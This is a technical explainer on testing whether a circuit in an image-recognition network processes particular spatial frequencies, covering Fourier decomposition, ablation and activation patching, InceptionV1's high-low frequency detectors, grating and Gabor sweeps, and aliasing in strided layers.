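# Testing whether a circuit in a vision model processes particular spatial frequencies

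## Spatial frequency, circuits and what a test must show

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a pattern over a given distance in an image. Soft shading across a wall has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a shirt has a high one. Image-recognition networks process both at once, and researchers sometimes claim that one part of a network, or circuit, handles fine detail, coarse structure, or the contrast between them. An experimenter can test such a claim by showing the network synthetic patterns of known frequency, showing it photographs filtered to a range of frequencies, disabling the suspected circuit, and measuring how frequency ranges interact when they appear together. No published study appears to have run all four tests on one circuit, so the evidence comes from studies that each ran some of them.

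### Images as sums of sine waves

A sine wave in an image looks like a set of soft parallel stripes, which vision scientists call a grating. *Transform domain* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook on imaging, gives its brightness at the point $(x, y)$ as

$$I(x,y) = M\big(1 + A\sin(2\pi(f_x x + f_y y) + \phi)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the mean brightness and $A$ is the amplitude, or contrast, between 0 and 1. Changing the phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways. $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the numbers of cycles along the two axes, and together they determine the frequency, $f = \sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2}$, and the orientation. When $f_y = 0$, the stripes are vertical.

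Any digital image equals a weighted sum of such waves. For a single row of $N$ pixels, Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, write the sum as

$$I[n] = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \alpha_k \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \phi_k\right),$$

where $k$ counts whole cycles across the row, and they show that these $N$ frequencies rebuild the row exactly. The list of amplitudes is the amplitude spectrum and the list of phases is the phase spectrum. The same decomposition works in two dimensions.

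Each wave covers the whole image, so waves can form a local feature only by cancelling elsewhere. The textbook chapter builds a thin line in an image 129 columns wide by adding cosines of equal weight. The first four produce a broad blur. With sixty-four, the waves add up at the centre and nearly cancel everywhere else, which leaves a sharp line. An edge likewise combines many frequencies, so a filter that removes one band (a range of frequencies) alters the edge without deleting it.

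Spatial frequency here is measured in cycles per image (cpi), counted across the width of the model's input. Many image classifiers take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, where 28 cpi corresponds to a period of 8 pixels and 56 cpi to a period of 4. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so the highest frequency that can be represented along a row or column is 112 cpi, called the Nyquist limit. Sampling a finer pattern produces a false coarse one, which is called aliasing. For example, a 150 cpi grating sampled at 224 points gives the same pixel values as a 74 cpi grating with a shifted phase.

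An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cpi. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) divided the range into seven one-octave bands centred from 1.75 to 112 cpi. The top band nominally runs from about 79 to 158 cpi, but it is partly empty because only diagonal or near-diagonal waves exist above 112 cpi.

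The width in pixels of a cycle at a given cpi depends on the input size. Enlarging the same photograph to 384 pixels leaves a 28 cpi pattern with 28 cycles but stretches each one to nearly 14 pixels. The network's learned filters stay the same size in pixels, so a preference measured at one input size may not hold at another.

Photographs do not spread their amplitude evenly over frequency. Field (1987) analysed six photographs of natural scenes and found that amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, so that power, its square, falls as $1/f^2$. A component at 56 cpi then has about an eighth of the amplitude of one at 7 cpi. There are, however, more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones, because the ring between $f$ and $2f$ in the plane of $(f_x, f_y)$ grows in area with $f^2$. The two trends cancel:

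$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{k}{u^2}\, 2\pi u\, du = 2\pi k \ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $f$. Each octave holds about the same energy. Field expected exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a power slope close to −2 for 12,000 patches of the van Hateren photographs, over more than a tenfold range of frequency.

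Other collections give other exponents. In *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, Randono (2025) found that amplitude fell as about $1/f^{1.5}$ in STL10, a set of small varied photographs, whereas *Transform domain* puts the usual exponent between 0.5 and 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the energy halves at each octave upward, so a photograph filtered to 56–112 cpi has about a third of the contrast of the same photograph filtered to 7–14 cpi. A unit that responds only to contrast would then appear tuned to low frequencies. Image borders also distort the spectrum. The Fourier sum joins the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, and the mismatch adds a bright cross to the spectrum. Randono masked out this cross before fitting the slope.

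Sine waves are also useful in these experiments because a linear operation that treats every position alike turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency, changing only its amplitude and phase. If a network were linear throughout, its responses to individual gratings would determine its response to any photograph, but each layer also applies a nonlinear step. An experimenter who has measured responses to gratings therefore still has to test photographs and combinations of frequency bands.

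### Parts of a network and ways to interfere with them

A unit is a single element of a network, and its activation is the number it computes for a given input. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one unit for every position. (Vision scientists use "channel" to mean a frequency-selective filter in the visual system, as do Subramanian and colleagues.) A unit may respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

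Vision transformers cut the image into patches and keep a vector of numbers for each. An attention head moves information between patches, weighting each patch by its relevance to the others, and an MLP block transforms each patch's vector separately. Heads and blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the step from layer $\ell$ to the next as

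$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + \sum_m m^{(\ell)},$$

with $a_h$ for the contributions of the heads and $m$ for those of the MLP blocks.

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal mechanisms, to Olah and colleagues' research programme. Żukowska and colleagues define a circuit by its connections alone, and call it faithful if the model restricted to those connections performs within a set margin of the full model. Their circuits for single object classes in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections.

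Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from language models. The experimenter saves activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts them one at a time into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are in English and concern a location, so patching components that process only those facts has no effect. Patching therefore finds only components that process the difference between the two inputs. For spatial frequency, the obvious pair is a photograph and the same photograph with one frequency band removed.

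### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "this circuit processes high frequencies" can mean at least four things:

1. A unit is tuned to a band: it responds more to patterns in the band than to equally strong patterns outside it.
2. A layer retains a band: its activations still contain enough to recover that part of the image.
3. The output relies on a band: the model's answers change when the band is missing or corrupted.
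4. A particular pathway carries that band to the output.

Gratings test tuning, and filtered photographs show whether the preference survives in ordinary scenes. To test whether a layer retains a band, the experimenter compares its activations with and without the band, or trains a simple decoder to recover the band. To test whether a network relies on a band, the experimenter changes the image and scores only the answers. Subramanian and colleagues did this with 76 networks and 14 people by adding noise one octave at a time. Their procedure treats each network as a whole and does not locate the units responsible. To test whether a particular pathway processes a band, the experimenter must ablate or patch parts of the network while controlling the bands in the input. Measuring how bands interact helps test both tuning and the pathway, since a response to fine detail alone may change when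 coarse structure is added.

None of the four follows from the others. A unit may respond most strongly to 56 cpi even if later layers don't use its signal. A model may rely on fine detail carried by many broadly responsive units, none of which is tuned to it. Proof that the output relies on a band doesn't identify which of several routes carries it.

Retention is the easiest of the four to overrate. The residual stream is a sum, so detail that enters it early tends to stay recoverable until a later component cancels it, whether or not anything uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful decoding supports the claim that a property is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise distinguishes recoverability from causal use in language models.

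### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A pathway is necessary for a function if the function fails without it, and sufficient if the function survives with the pathway alone. It is specific if disabling it spares other functions. Patching can test a version of either necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. Inserting the pathway's activations from the band-removed photograph into a run on the intact one tests whether the pathway is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The reverse insertion tests whether the pathway is sufficient to restore it.

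Heimersheim and Nanda use two small logic circuits to show why neither result implies the other. Suppose an output needs both a texture signal and an outline signal. Breaking either one destroys the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If instead two routes carry the same texture signal and the output needs only one of them, restoring either route is enough and breaking one has no effect. A pathway can therefore contribute to the output even when ablating it causes no visible loss. The sufficiency test can also mislead, because a component late in the network receives everything that earlier layers have computed. Patching it can restore a behaviour even though the selective processing happened upstream, and patching the whole final layer would restore the behaviour for any frequency band.

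To show that a pathway is specific to high frequencies, an experimenter must test whether ablating it spares the model's use of low frequencies, and whether this does more harm than ablating a matched control, a random set of components of the same number, layer and activation size. Żukowska and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in a different setting. They suppressed the circuits through which misleading text pasted on a photograph fools CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not reproduce this pattern.

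In the language-model experiments of *What Would Falsify It?*, control edits along a direction computed from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect of comparably sized edits along the meaningful direction. Without this control, the whole effect would have counted as evidence for the hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis and its rivals predict

A test of whether a pathway processes high frequencies should also consider two alternative hypotheses. One is that the pathway is general-purpose and carries much of the image's information, so removing it harms performance generally. The other is that the pathway is tuned to contrast or colour, and seems to respond to fine detail only because contrast or colour varied with frequency in the test images. The table lists the results expected under each hypothesis.

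| Test | High-frequency pathway | General-purpose pathway | Pathway tuned to contrast or colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings of varying frequency | Response peaks in the high band, at every contrast and in grey as well as colour | Broad response with no stable peak | Apparent peak vanishes once contrast is equal, or once the gratings are grey |
| Photographs filtered to one band, with equal contrast | Strong response to the high band, weak to the low | Similar response to both | Similar response to both if contrast drives it; weak response to both if colour drives it and the images are grey |
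| Ablation (necessity and specificity) | Loss of high-band information, with low-band use spared; more harm than a matched control does | Loss in all bands | Loss follows the contrast or colour of the images, whatever their band |
| Patching from the intact photograph into the band-removed one (sufficiency) | Restores answers lost with the high band, not those lost with the low | Restores some of both | Restores answers whenever the two images differ in contrast or colour, even with the same bands present |
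| High and low bands together | Low band changes the response little | Low band adds to the response or masks it | Any added band changes the response by raising total contrast; for colour, only added colour matters |

The last row would be different for a pathway that compares fine detail with coarse structure. The pathway's response to both bands together should differ sharply from the sum of its responses to each alone.

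Ablation on ordinary photographs does little to distinguish the three columns, because a drop in accuracy is compatible with all of them. Low-band images reveal the general-purpose pathway. To detect the other alternative, the experimenter has to vary contrast and colour independently of frequency. Colour is a realistic confound, since *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that a group of InceptionV1 units which respond to fine patterns also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas. Mixed cases are also likely. A pathway may prefer both high frequencies and green, and the experimenter then has to measure how much of its effect remains when the images are grey.

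Even if a pathway behaves as the second column predicts in every row, other pathways may do so too. According to Joshi and colleagues, an ablation result establishes the effect of that ablation on the inputs tested but does not identify a unique location for the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, stress-test at least one, and state how the conclusion changes if it fails. For a frequency pathway, one such assumption is that the filtered photographs still resemble the images the network was trained on. If they do not, accuracy may fall as much because the pictures are unfamiliar as because the band is missing.

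## The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1

The best-described candidate for a frequency circuit is a family of fifteen units in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1. Each unit responds to fine texture on one side of a small window and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other. Olah and colleagues introduced these units in 2020 as one of several cues the network seems to use to find object boundaries, especially against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues, described them fully a year later. They claim that the units detect a change of frequency across space rather than a single band, so a grating that fills the whole window should barely activate them.

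### What excites the units

Schubert and colleagues began with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. For the high-low units, this produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, at an angle that differed from unit to unit. For unit 136, they also generated a batch of images with an extra term in the objective that favoured variety, and the frequency contrast appeared in all of them. Schubert and colleagues call this a causal link, since a pixel changes only if the change raises the activation. The pattern is enough to excite the unit, but the optimiser can alter colour and contrast along with frequency, and the fine side appeared only in greens and magentas, so these images do not isolate frequency as the cause.

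Schubert and colleagues next collected the crops that most strongly activated unit 136 from ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. Many showed a sharp, textured object, such as a microphone's latticework or a hummingbird's head feathers, against a blurred background. Others showed an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. They distinguish the units from boundary detectors because the units also fired at some frequency changes that were not at the edge of an object.

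Contrast is a confound in these photographs. Blurring a surface removes contrast as well as fine detail, so a unit that compared contrast on the two sides would respond strongly to many of the same crops. The strongest examples can also misrepresent how a unit usually behaves. Gorton (2024) guarded against this in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* by sampling images from ten equal intervals between zero activation and the maximum. Nobody appears to have published such a sample for the high-low units.

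For more control, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine pattern beside a coarse one, then varied the orientation of the arrangement and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. They don't give a minimum ratio for a unit to respond, and they don't describe a condition in which the two sides differed only in contrast or one side was blank.

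Units that detect the same thing at different angles are called rotationally equivariant. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a direct check for this, which is to rotate images that excite one unit and see whether the other units fire in turn. They cite the family of curve detectors, on which researchers had already run this check.

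### How the weights produce the response

These units could get their orientation in two ways. The preceding layer, conv2d2, might already contain units that detect oriented changes of frequency, whose signals mixed3a would pass on or refine. Or conv2d2 might contain only units that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and the orientation would come from the spatial arrangement of mixed3a's positive and negative weights.

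Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights to decide between the two explanations. Most of the conv2d2 units that feed mixed3a unit 110 fall into two clusters, one that excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and one that does the reverse. The other high-low units draw on the same clusters in different spatial arrangements. One cluster appears to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones, which favours the second explanation.

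To check that the clusters were real, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers as a combination of a few simpler patterns. Write $W_d(p,c)$ for the weight from channel $c$ of conv2d2, at relative position $p$, to detector $d$. With two factors the approximation is

$$W_d(p,c) \approx S_d^{H}(p)\,H(c) + S_d^{L}(p)\,L(c), \qquad H(c),\, L(c) \ge 0.$$

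The lists $H$ and $L$ give the share of each channel in the two factors and are the same for all the detectors. The maps $S_d^H$ and $S_d^L$ differ between detectors and show where each factor excites or inhibits the detector. In ordinary NMF, no number can be negative, but Schubert and colleagues applied this restriction only to the channel lists because the spatial maps need negative numbers to represent inhibition.

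Feature visualisation of the two factors gave one generic fine texture and one generic coarse texture, hence the names HF-factor and LF-factor. The five largest channel weights run from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. No single channel carries either signal, so silencing either one would require intervening on a combination of channels.

In every detector they show, the two spatial maps are close to mirror images: where the HF-factor excites, the LF-factor inhibits. If the symmetry were exact, so that $S_d^L = -S_d^H$, the detector would compute

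$$a_d = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_d + \sum_p S_d^H(p)\,\big[h(p) - \ell(p)\big]\Big),$$

where $h(p)$ and $\ell(p)$ are the strengths of the two factors at position $p$, $b_d$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The formula predicts that a texture filling the window produces little response, provided the positive and negative weights balance, because $h-\ell$ is then the same everywhere. It also predicts that fine texture beside a blank area contributes part of the full signal. Whether that part is enough to make the unit fire depends on $b_d$. The published tests therefore leave open whether a detector needs both sides or fires for fine texture next to nothing at all.

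One conv2d2 unit looked like an exception. Unit 181 detects a contrast between textures, so it already has some spatial structure. If mixed3a unit 70 used that structure, the weights between the two units should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. The weights instead follow the HF-factor's pattern, perhaps because unit 181 responds more strongly to fine textures.

The evidence comes from what the two factors respond to and how regularly the detectors arrange them, not from the number of factors, because NMF returns as many as the experimenter requests. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture may have contributed to the result. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a the signal passes through a bottleneck layer with few channels, and multiplying the weights through that layer already gives a structure much like a factorisation. However, they recovered similar factors in networks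 without the bottleneck. They do not report how much of the original weights the two factors reproduce.

They then tested the factors with artificial images that each contained one frequency. Rotating the pattern made little difference to either factor. Averaged over orientation, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. This is the study's most direct measurement of frequency tuning, but its scale is hard to convert into cycles per image. The wavelengths ranged from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. The shortest would be about 22 pixels on a 224-pixel input, but the filter sizes and strides imply that a conv2d2 unit receives input from a patch only 19 pixels wide. The test images were therefore probably smaller, but the article does not give their size in pixels.

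By the same arithmetic, a mixed3a detector of this type has a window of 43 pixels. On a 224-pixel input, a wave below about 5 cpi does not complete one cycle in that window. "Low frequency" may therefore mean little more than "smooth" here. Replacing the low-frequency side of the stimulus with plain grey would show whether the coarse pattern matters.

### What the linear approximation can hide

Schubert and colleagues also factorised the connections to mixed3a from conv2d1, one layer further back. No single set of weights links these two layers, so they removed the non-linear steps in between and treated what remained as one linear map. They say this gives a reasonable intuition for how a change in an early unit would affect a later one, though it is not a great approximation of the model's behaviour.

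A linear map that omits the ReLUs between layers can miss a real connection. Suppose one intermediate unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a later unit adds them. The later unit's activation is $|x|$, so it responds to $x$ of either sign, but without the ReLUs the sum is $x - x = 0$. Frequency detectors probably depend on this kind of operation, because the output of a linear filter changes sign as a grating slides past it, and a unit that responds wherever the stripes fall has to discard the sign. Schubert and colleagues treated positive and negative influences separately, which keeps such pairs from cancelling. Even so, the linear map cannot show which route is active for a given photograph, or whether a strongly weighted unit fires.

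The problem also affects the conv2d2 weights, though less severely. Olah and colleagues note that multiplying weights through this kind of bottleneck ignores one ReLU.

### Use in later layers

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the high-low units most often in boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked its units by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of their weights from all the high-low units. Eight of the top twenty take part in some form of boundary detection. The layer's other uses include detecting bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, and textures.

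Unit 345 detects vertical boundaries, and high-low units that detect a change across a vertical line excite it whichever side has the fine texture. The direction of the change matters in mixed3a but has little effect one layer later. Negative weights also help detect boundaries. In unit 314, a double boundary detector, they appear where a surface should continue without a break.

Eight out of twenty is suggestive, but the article does not report what share of all mixed3b units detect boundaries, so there is no base rate for comparison. Large weights may not produce a large effect, because the effect also depends on how strongly the high-low units fire. The boundary detectors also use edges, colour contrasts and line endings, any of which could make up for a missing frequency signal.

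A unit with a label such as "boundary detector" can also combine more than one feature. Unit 376 is one of the four object-boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues illustrate. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and found that unit 376 appears to split into a generic boundary detector and one specific to fur. The high-low units might contribute to only one of these.

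### Other networks and the mouse visual cortex

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other networks. Measured as layer index divided by number of layers, the units' depth was 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and 33% in InceptionV4, the same as in InceptionV1. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Factorising the weights again gave an HF-factor and an LF-factor in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, though they don't display units from InceptionV3. Because similar units recur across networks, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, all these networks are convolutional, and the comparison relies on visualisations and weights, so it has the same gaps as the InceptionV1 evidence.

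Later evidence is more limited. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trained simple classifiers (probes) to recognise high-low frequency contrast from a network's activations. The probes were most accurate at intermediate layers, which fits the 2021 finding but is evidence only that the network retains this information. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 directions from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The directions most useful for estimating depth fell into three families, one of which tracks local transitions in frequency. This extends the idea to a different architecture and task, but it does not replicate the circuit, because these are directions in a learned dictionary and nobody has traced how the transformer computes them.

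The closest parallel comes from a study of mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, in which Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons as the animals viewed photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate twenty images that should all excite it strongly but differ as much as possible. For many neurons, the images divided into an area that had to contain a fixed pattern and an area that could contain any crop of a preferred texture. In 76.5% of the neurons analysed, the texture area had the higher median frequency, and the researchers say this "closely parallels" the high-low detectors.

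Ding and colleagues then tested the two areas in live mice. Blanking the fixed pattern in a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74% of its original size, and blanking the texture, usually the finer of the two areas, reduced it to 33%. A further experiment, run on the predictive model instead of the mice, replaced birds and their backgrounds with gratings. Of the neurons, 39.2% responded most to a boundary defined by frequency alone, 21.6% to one defined by orientation alone, and 38.3% to a combination. In natural photographs, the model's responses depended only weakly on frequency, with median correlations of 0.09 for the texture area and −0.14 for the fixed one.

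### The missing interventions

Schubert and colleagues' experiments either change the image and record a unit's response, or read influence from the weights. They report no ablation and no tests on photographs filtered to controlled frequency bands. They also don't report rebuilding the detectors by hand, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did for curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*. Those artificial curve detectors approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. A hand-built high-low frequency detector would test whether the two factors and their spatial maps are enough to reproduce the tuning.

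The easiest experiment still to be done is adapted from the mouse study. An experimenter would take greyscale photographs with a frequency boundary, equalise the contrast on the two sides, and show each side alone and then both together. If the response to fine texture beside plain grey matched the response to the full image, the unit would be detecting where texture stops, and the low-frequency half of its name would be misleading. Swapping the contrasts while keeping the frequencies fixed would test the contrast explanation.

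To test whether the HF-factor is necessary, the experimenter would replace the component of the conv2d2 activations along its direction with that component's average value, then record all fifteen detectors. Their response to frequency boundaries should fall sharply, while mixed3a units that respond to curves or colour should change little. Doing the same to random directions of similar activation size would serve as a control. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) suggests a complementary test of sufficiency, in which connections are removed while one feature's responses are preserved. If the factorisation is right, a high-low unit's surviving connections should come mostly from the channels with large weights in $H$ and $L$.

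The downstream claim can be tested separately by holding all fifteen units at their average activations. If the claim is right, boundary detector 345 should respond less to vertical boundaries defined only by frequency, and about as strongly as before to those defined only by colour or brightness. Equal losses for all three would suggest that the units contribute to the detector's response in general. The matched control would be to hold fifteen random mixed3a units of similar activation size at their averages. Classification accuracy is a poor measure because the network may still be able to identify the object from the other boundary cues.

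Ablating only the fifteen units assumes that no others represent high-low contrast. Gorton found directions for curves that fill gaps between the known curve units, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that individual curve neurons show only fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. If high-low contrast is similarly spread across mixed3a, ablating the fifteen units would leave some of it behind, and a weak effect would be poor evidence that the network doesn't depend on it. A probe trained on the remaining units to tell which side of an image has the finer texture would show how much information the ablation missed.

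## Measuring tuning with gratings and other synthetic stimuli

Physiologists find a visual neuron's preferred frequency by showing the animal gratings of different frequencies and recording how strongly the neuron fires. The same experiment is easier on a network because it gives the same activation each time it receives the same image. Plotting a unit's response against frequency gives a tuning curve. Schubert and colleagues ran a small version of this test on the two texture factors in InceptionV1, but without a scale in pixels. A full sweep of frequencies gives the curve's peak and width in cycles per image.

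### Gratings, Gabor patches and noise

On an input $N$ pixels wide, a grating with a frequency of $f$ cpi and orientation $\theta$ has the brightness

$$I(x,y) = M\left[1 + A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f x'}{N} + \phi\right)\right], \qquad x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are in pixels and $M$, $A$ and $\phi$ are the mean brightness, contrast and phase. A grating comes as close as any image can to containing a single frequency. It also fills the whole image, which makes it a poor stimulus for the high-low frequency detectors.

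A Gabor patch is a grating that fades out smoothly from its centre:

$$I(x,y) = M\left[1 + A\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f x'}{N} + \phi\right)\right], \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre of the patch, $\sigma$ sets its size and $\gamma$ its elongation. Confining the pattern to a patch spreads its spectrum over a range of frequencies. The spectrum of a round patch is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $N/(2\pi\sigma)$ cpi, or about 1 cpi when $\sigma$ is 35 pixels and the input is 224 pixels wide. At half its height, that spectrum covers 0.06 octaves for a patch at 56 cpi, but 1.5 octaves for one at 2.5 cpi. Making $\sigma$ proportional to the wavelength keeps the width constant in octaves, but low-frequency patches then cover more of the image than high-frequency ones.

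The third option is band-limited noise, a random texture whose frequencies all lie near a chosen value. Sanz Leon, Vanzetta and colleagues (2012), in *Motion Clouds*, give a recipe for moving textures that also works for still images. The experimenter gives each wave a random phase and an amplitude proportional to

$$E(f) = \frac{1}{f}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln(f/f_0)}{\ln\big((f_0+B)/f_0\big)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

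then adds the waves together. $f_0$ sets the centre of the band and $B$ its width. The result is equivalent to scattering many small patches at random positions. Sanz Leon and colleagues chose this envelope partly because the light and dark parts of a Gabor patch do not cancel exactly, so a patch can change the mean brightness of the image. With $\sigma$ at 35 pixels, the imbalance is about 5% of the envelope's total at 2.5 cpi and negligible from 5 cpi upward.

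Noise lets the experimenter produce many different images with the same spectrum and regenerate any of them from its random seed. However, its brightness has no natural upper limit. If the standard deviation is a third of the mean brightness, about 0.3% of pixels fall outside the displayable range, and clipping them adds frequencies from outside the band. To compare noise with gratings, the experimenter should match their standard deviations. A grating's standard deviation is $MA/\sqrt{2}$.

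### Running the sweep

1. Generate the patterns at the model's input size and apply the colour normalisation used in training. Resizing them afterwards would change their frequencies in cycles per pixel.
2. Step through frequency on a logarithmic scale, in half-octaves or finer, from about 2 cpi to just below 112. At each frequency, vary orientation, phase and contrast.
3. Record the activations, normally after the unit's nonlinearity. In a convolutional channel, the central unit can stand for the rest.
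4. Combine the responses over phase and then over orientation, by averaging or by taking the maximum, to get one number for each frequency and contrast.
5. Fit a Gaussian on a log-frequency axis.
6. Report the peak, the bandwidth and the quality of the fit.

The curve in step 5 is

$$R(f) = b + a\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 f - \log_2 f_0)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $b$ is the baseline, $a$ the height and $f_0$ the preferred frequency. The full width at half height is $2.355s$ octaves. For example, a unit with $f_0 = 28$ cpi and $s = 0.5$ has a bandwidth of 1.18 octaves and responds at half its height or more between about 19 and 42 cpi. Some units respond to everything below or above a certain frequency, and for these a fitted peak means little. If the largest response falls at either end of the sweep, the experimenter has found only a bound on the preferred frequency.

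### What earlier sweeps found

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) measured tuning in eight convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They used 1,500 full-field gratings, covering 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cpi, 15 orientations and four phases. For each channel, they averaged the responses over orientation, phase and position, and took the frequency with the largest average as the preferred one. They then fitted a Gaussian on a log axis and divided its width by the peak frequency.

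Jang and Tong trained each architecture three times: on sharp photographs only, on photographs with occasional mild blur, and on an equal mixture of sharp images and four levels of blur. The networks trained only on sharp images preferred the highest frequencies, and those trained on the strongest blur preferred the lowest. Blur training also widened the tuning in most networks, especially in the middle layers. Because the architecture stayed the same, the training images must have caused the shift. Tuning alone cannot establish that standard networks favour high frequencies in their classification decisions, though Jang and Tong take the result as support for that view.

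The 25 grating frequencies rise in equal steps of 4.48 cpi, so 13 of them lie above 56 cpi and only two cover the lowest octave. A log-frequency fit therefore has little data to constrain it at the low end. A smaller problem occurs at the top frequency, 112 cpi, where a vertical grating has exactly two pixels per cycle. At two of the four phases, both pixels have the mean brightness, so the image is blank.

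In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) used Gabor patches with a $\sigma$ of 35 pixels. Their 1,000 images covered every combination of ten frequencies (2.5 to 56 cpi in half-octave steps), ten orientations and ten phases. They recorded the response of the central unit in each channel, averaged it over orientation and phase, and discarded units whose frequency tuning curve was completely flat.

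They compared standard versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with versions trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny image changes designed to cause errors. In each network, they studied the layer that best predicted neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex. Many units in both kinds of network peaked at 56 cpi, the top of the sweep, so their true preference could be 56 cpi or higher. In the macaque data, only 4 of 101 neurons fell in the corresponding range. This comparison assumes the networks' input spans 6.4 degrees of visual angle. Doubling that angle would halve the networks' frequencies in cycles per degree.

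Kong and colleagues scored the match as one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of preferred frequency. Robust training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The standard deviations, from repeated samples of 150 units, were between 0.03 and 0.04, so the ResNet-18 difference is only about half a standard deviation. A comparison of 40 networks gave firmer support: the score had a correlation of 0.54 with accuracy on adversarial images.

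These studies provide a base rate for frequency preferences. If most units in a layer prefer high frequencies, a candidate pathway whose units peak at 56 cpi is not unusual, and the experimenter has to show that its preference differs from that of the layer as a whole. The base rate also depends on training. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) showed full-field gratings to eight networks trained to predict the activity of mouse neurons, and found an average preference for only 0.126 cycles per pixel, or about one cycle every 8 pixels.

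The spacing between orientations matters too. A filter spanning 43 pixels can be selective to within about 5 degrees at 56 cpi. Kong and colleagues tested orientations about 19 degrees apart, so such a filter's preferred orientation could fall between two of them. The filter could then appear to prefer a lower frequency, where its orientation tuning is broader.

### Aliasing in strided layers

A layer with a stride of 4 computes its output only at every fourth pixel. On a 224-pixel input, that leaves 56 samples across the image, which can represent at most 28 cycles. A vertical grating at 100 cpi produces a pattern of 12 cycles, because $100 - 2 \times 56 = -12$ and the sign only reverses the phase. Gratings at 44 and 68 cpi also produce 12 cycles.

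The filter operates on the full-resolution image, so a first-layer unit's response to 100 cpi is correct. The ambiguity affects the next layer, which receives the same 12-cycle pattern for all these frequencies. A second-layer unit that responds to that pattern can have peaks at 12, 44, 68 and 100 cpi, with heights that depend on how strongly the first-layer filters pass each frequency. A single Gaussian fitted to two such peaks may be centred on a frequency the unit hardly responds to. Before interpreting an extra peak, the experimenter should check whether it is an alias of the main one at any stride between the input and the unit.

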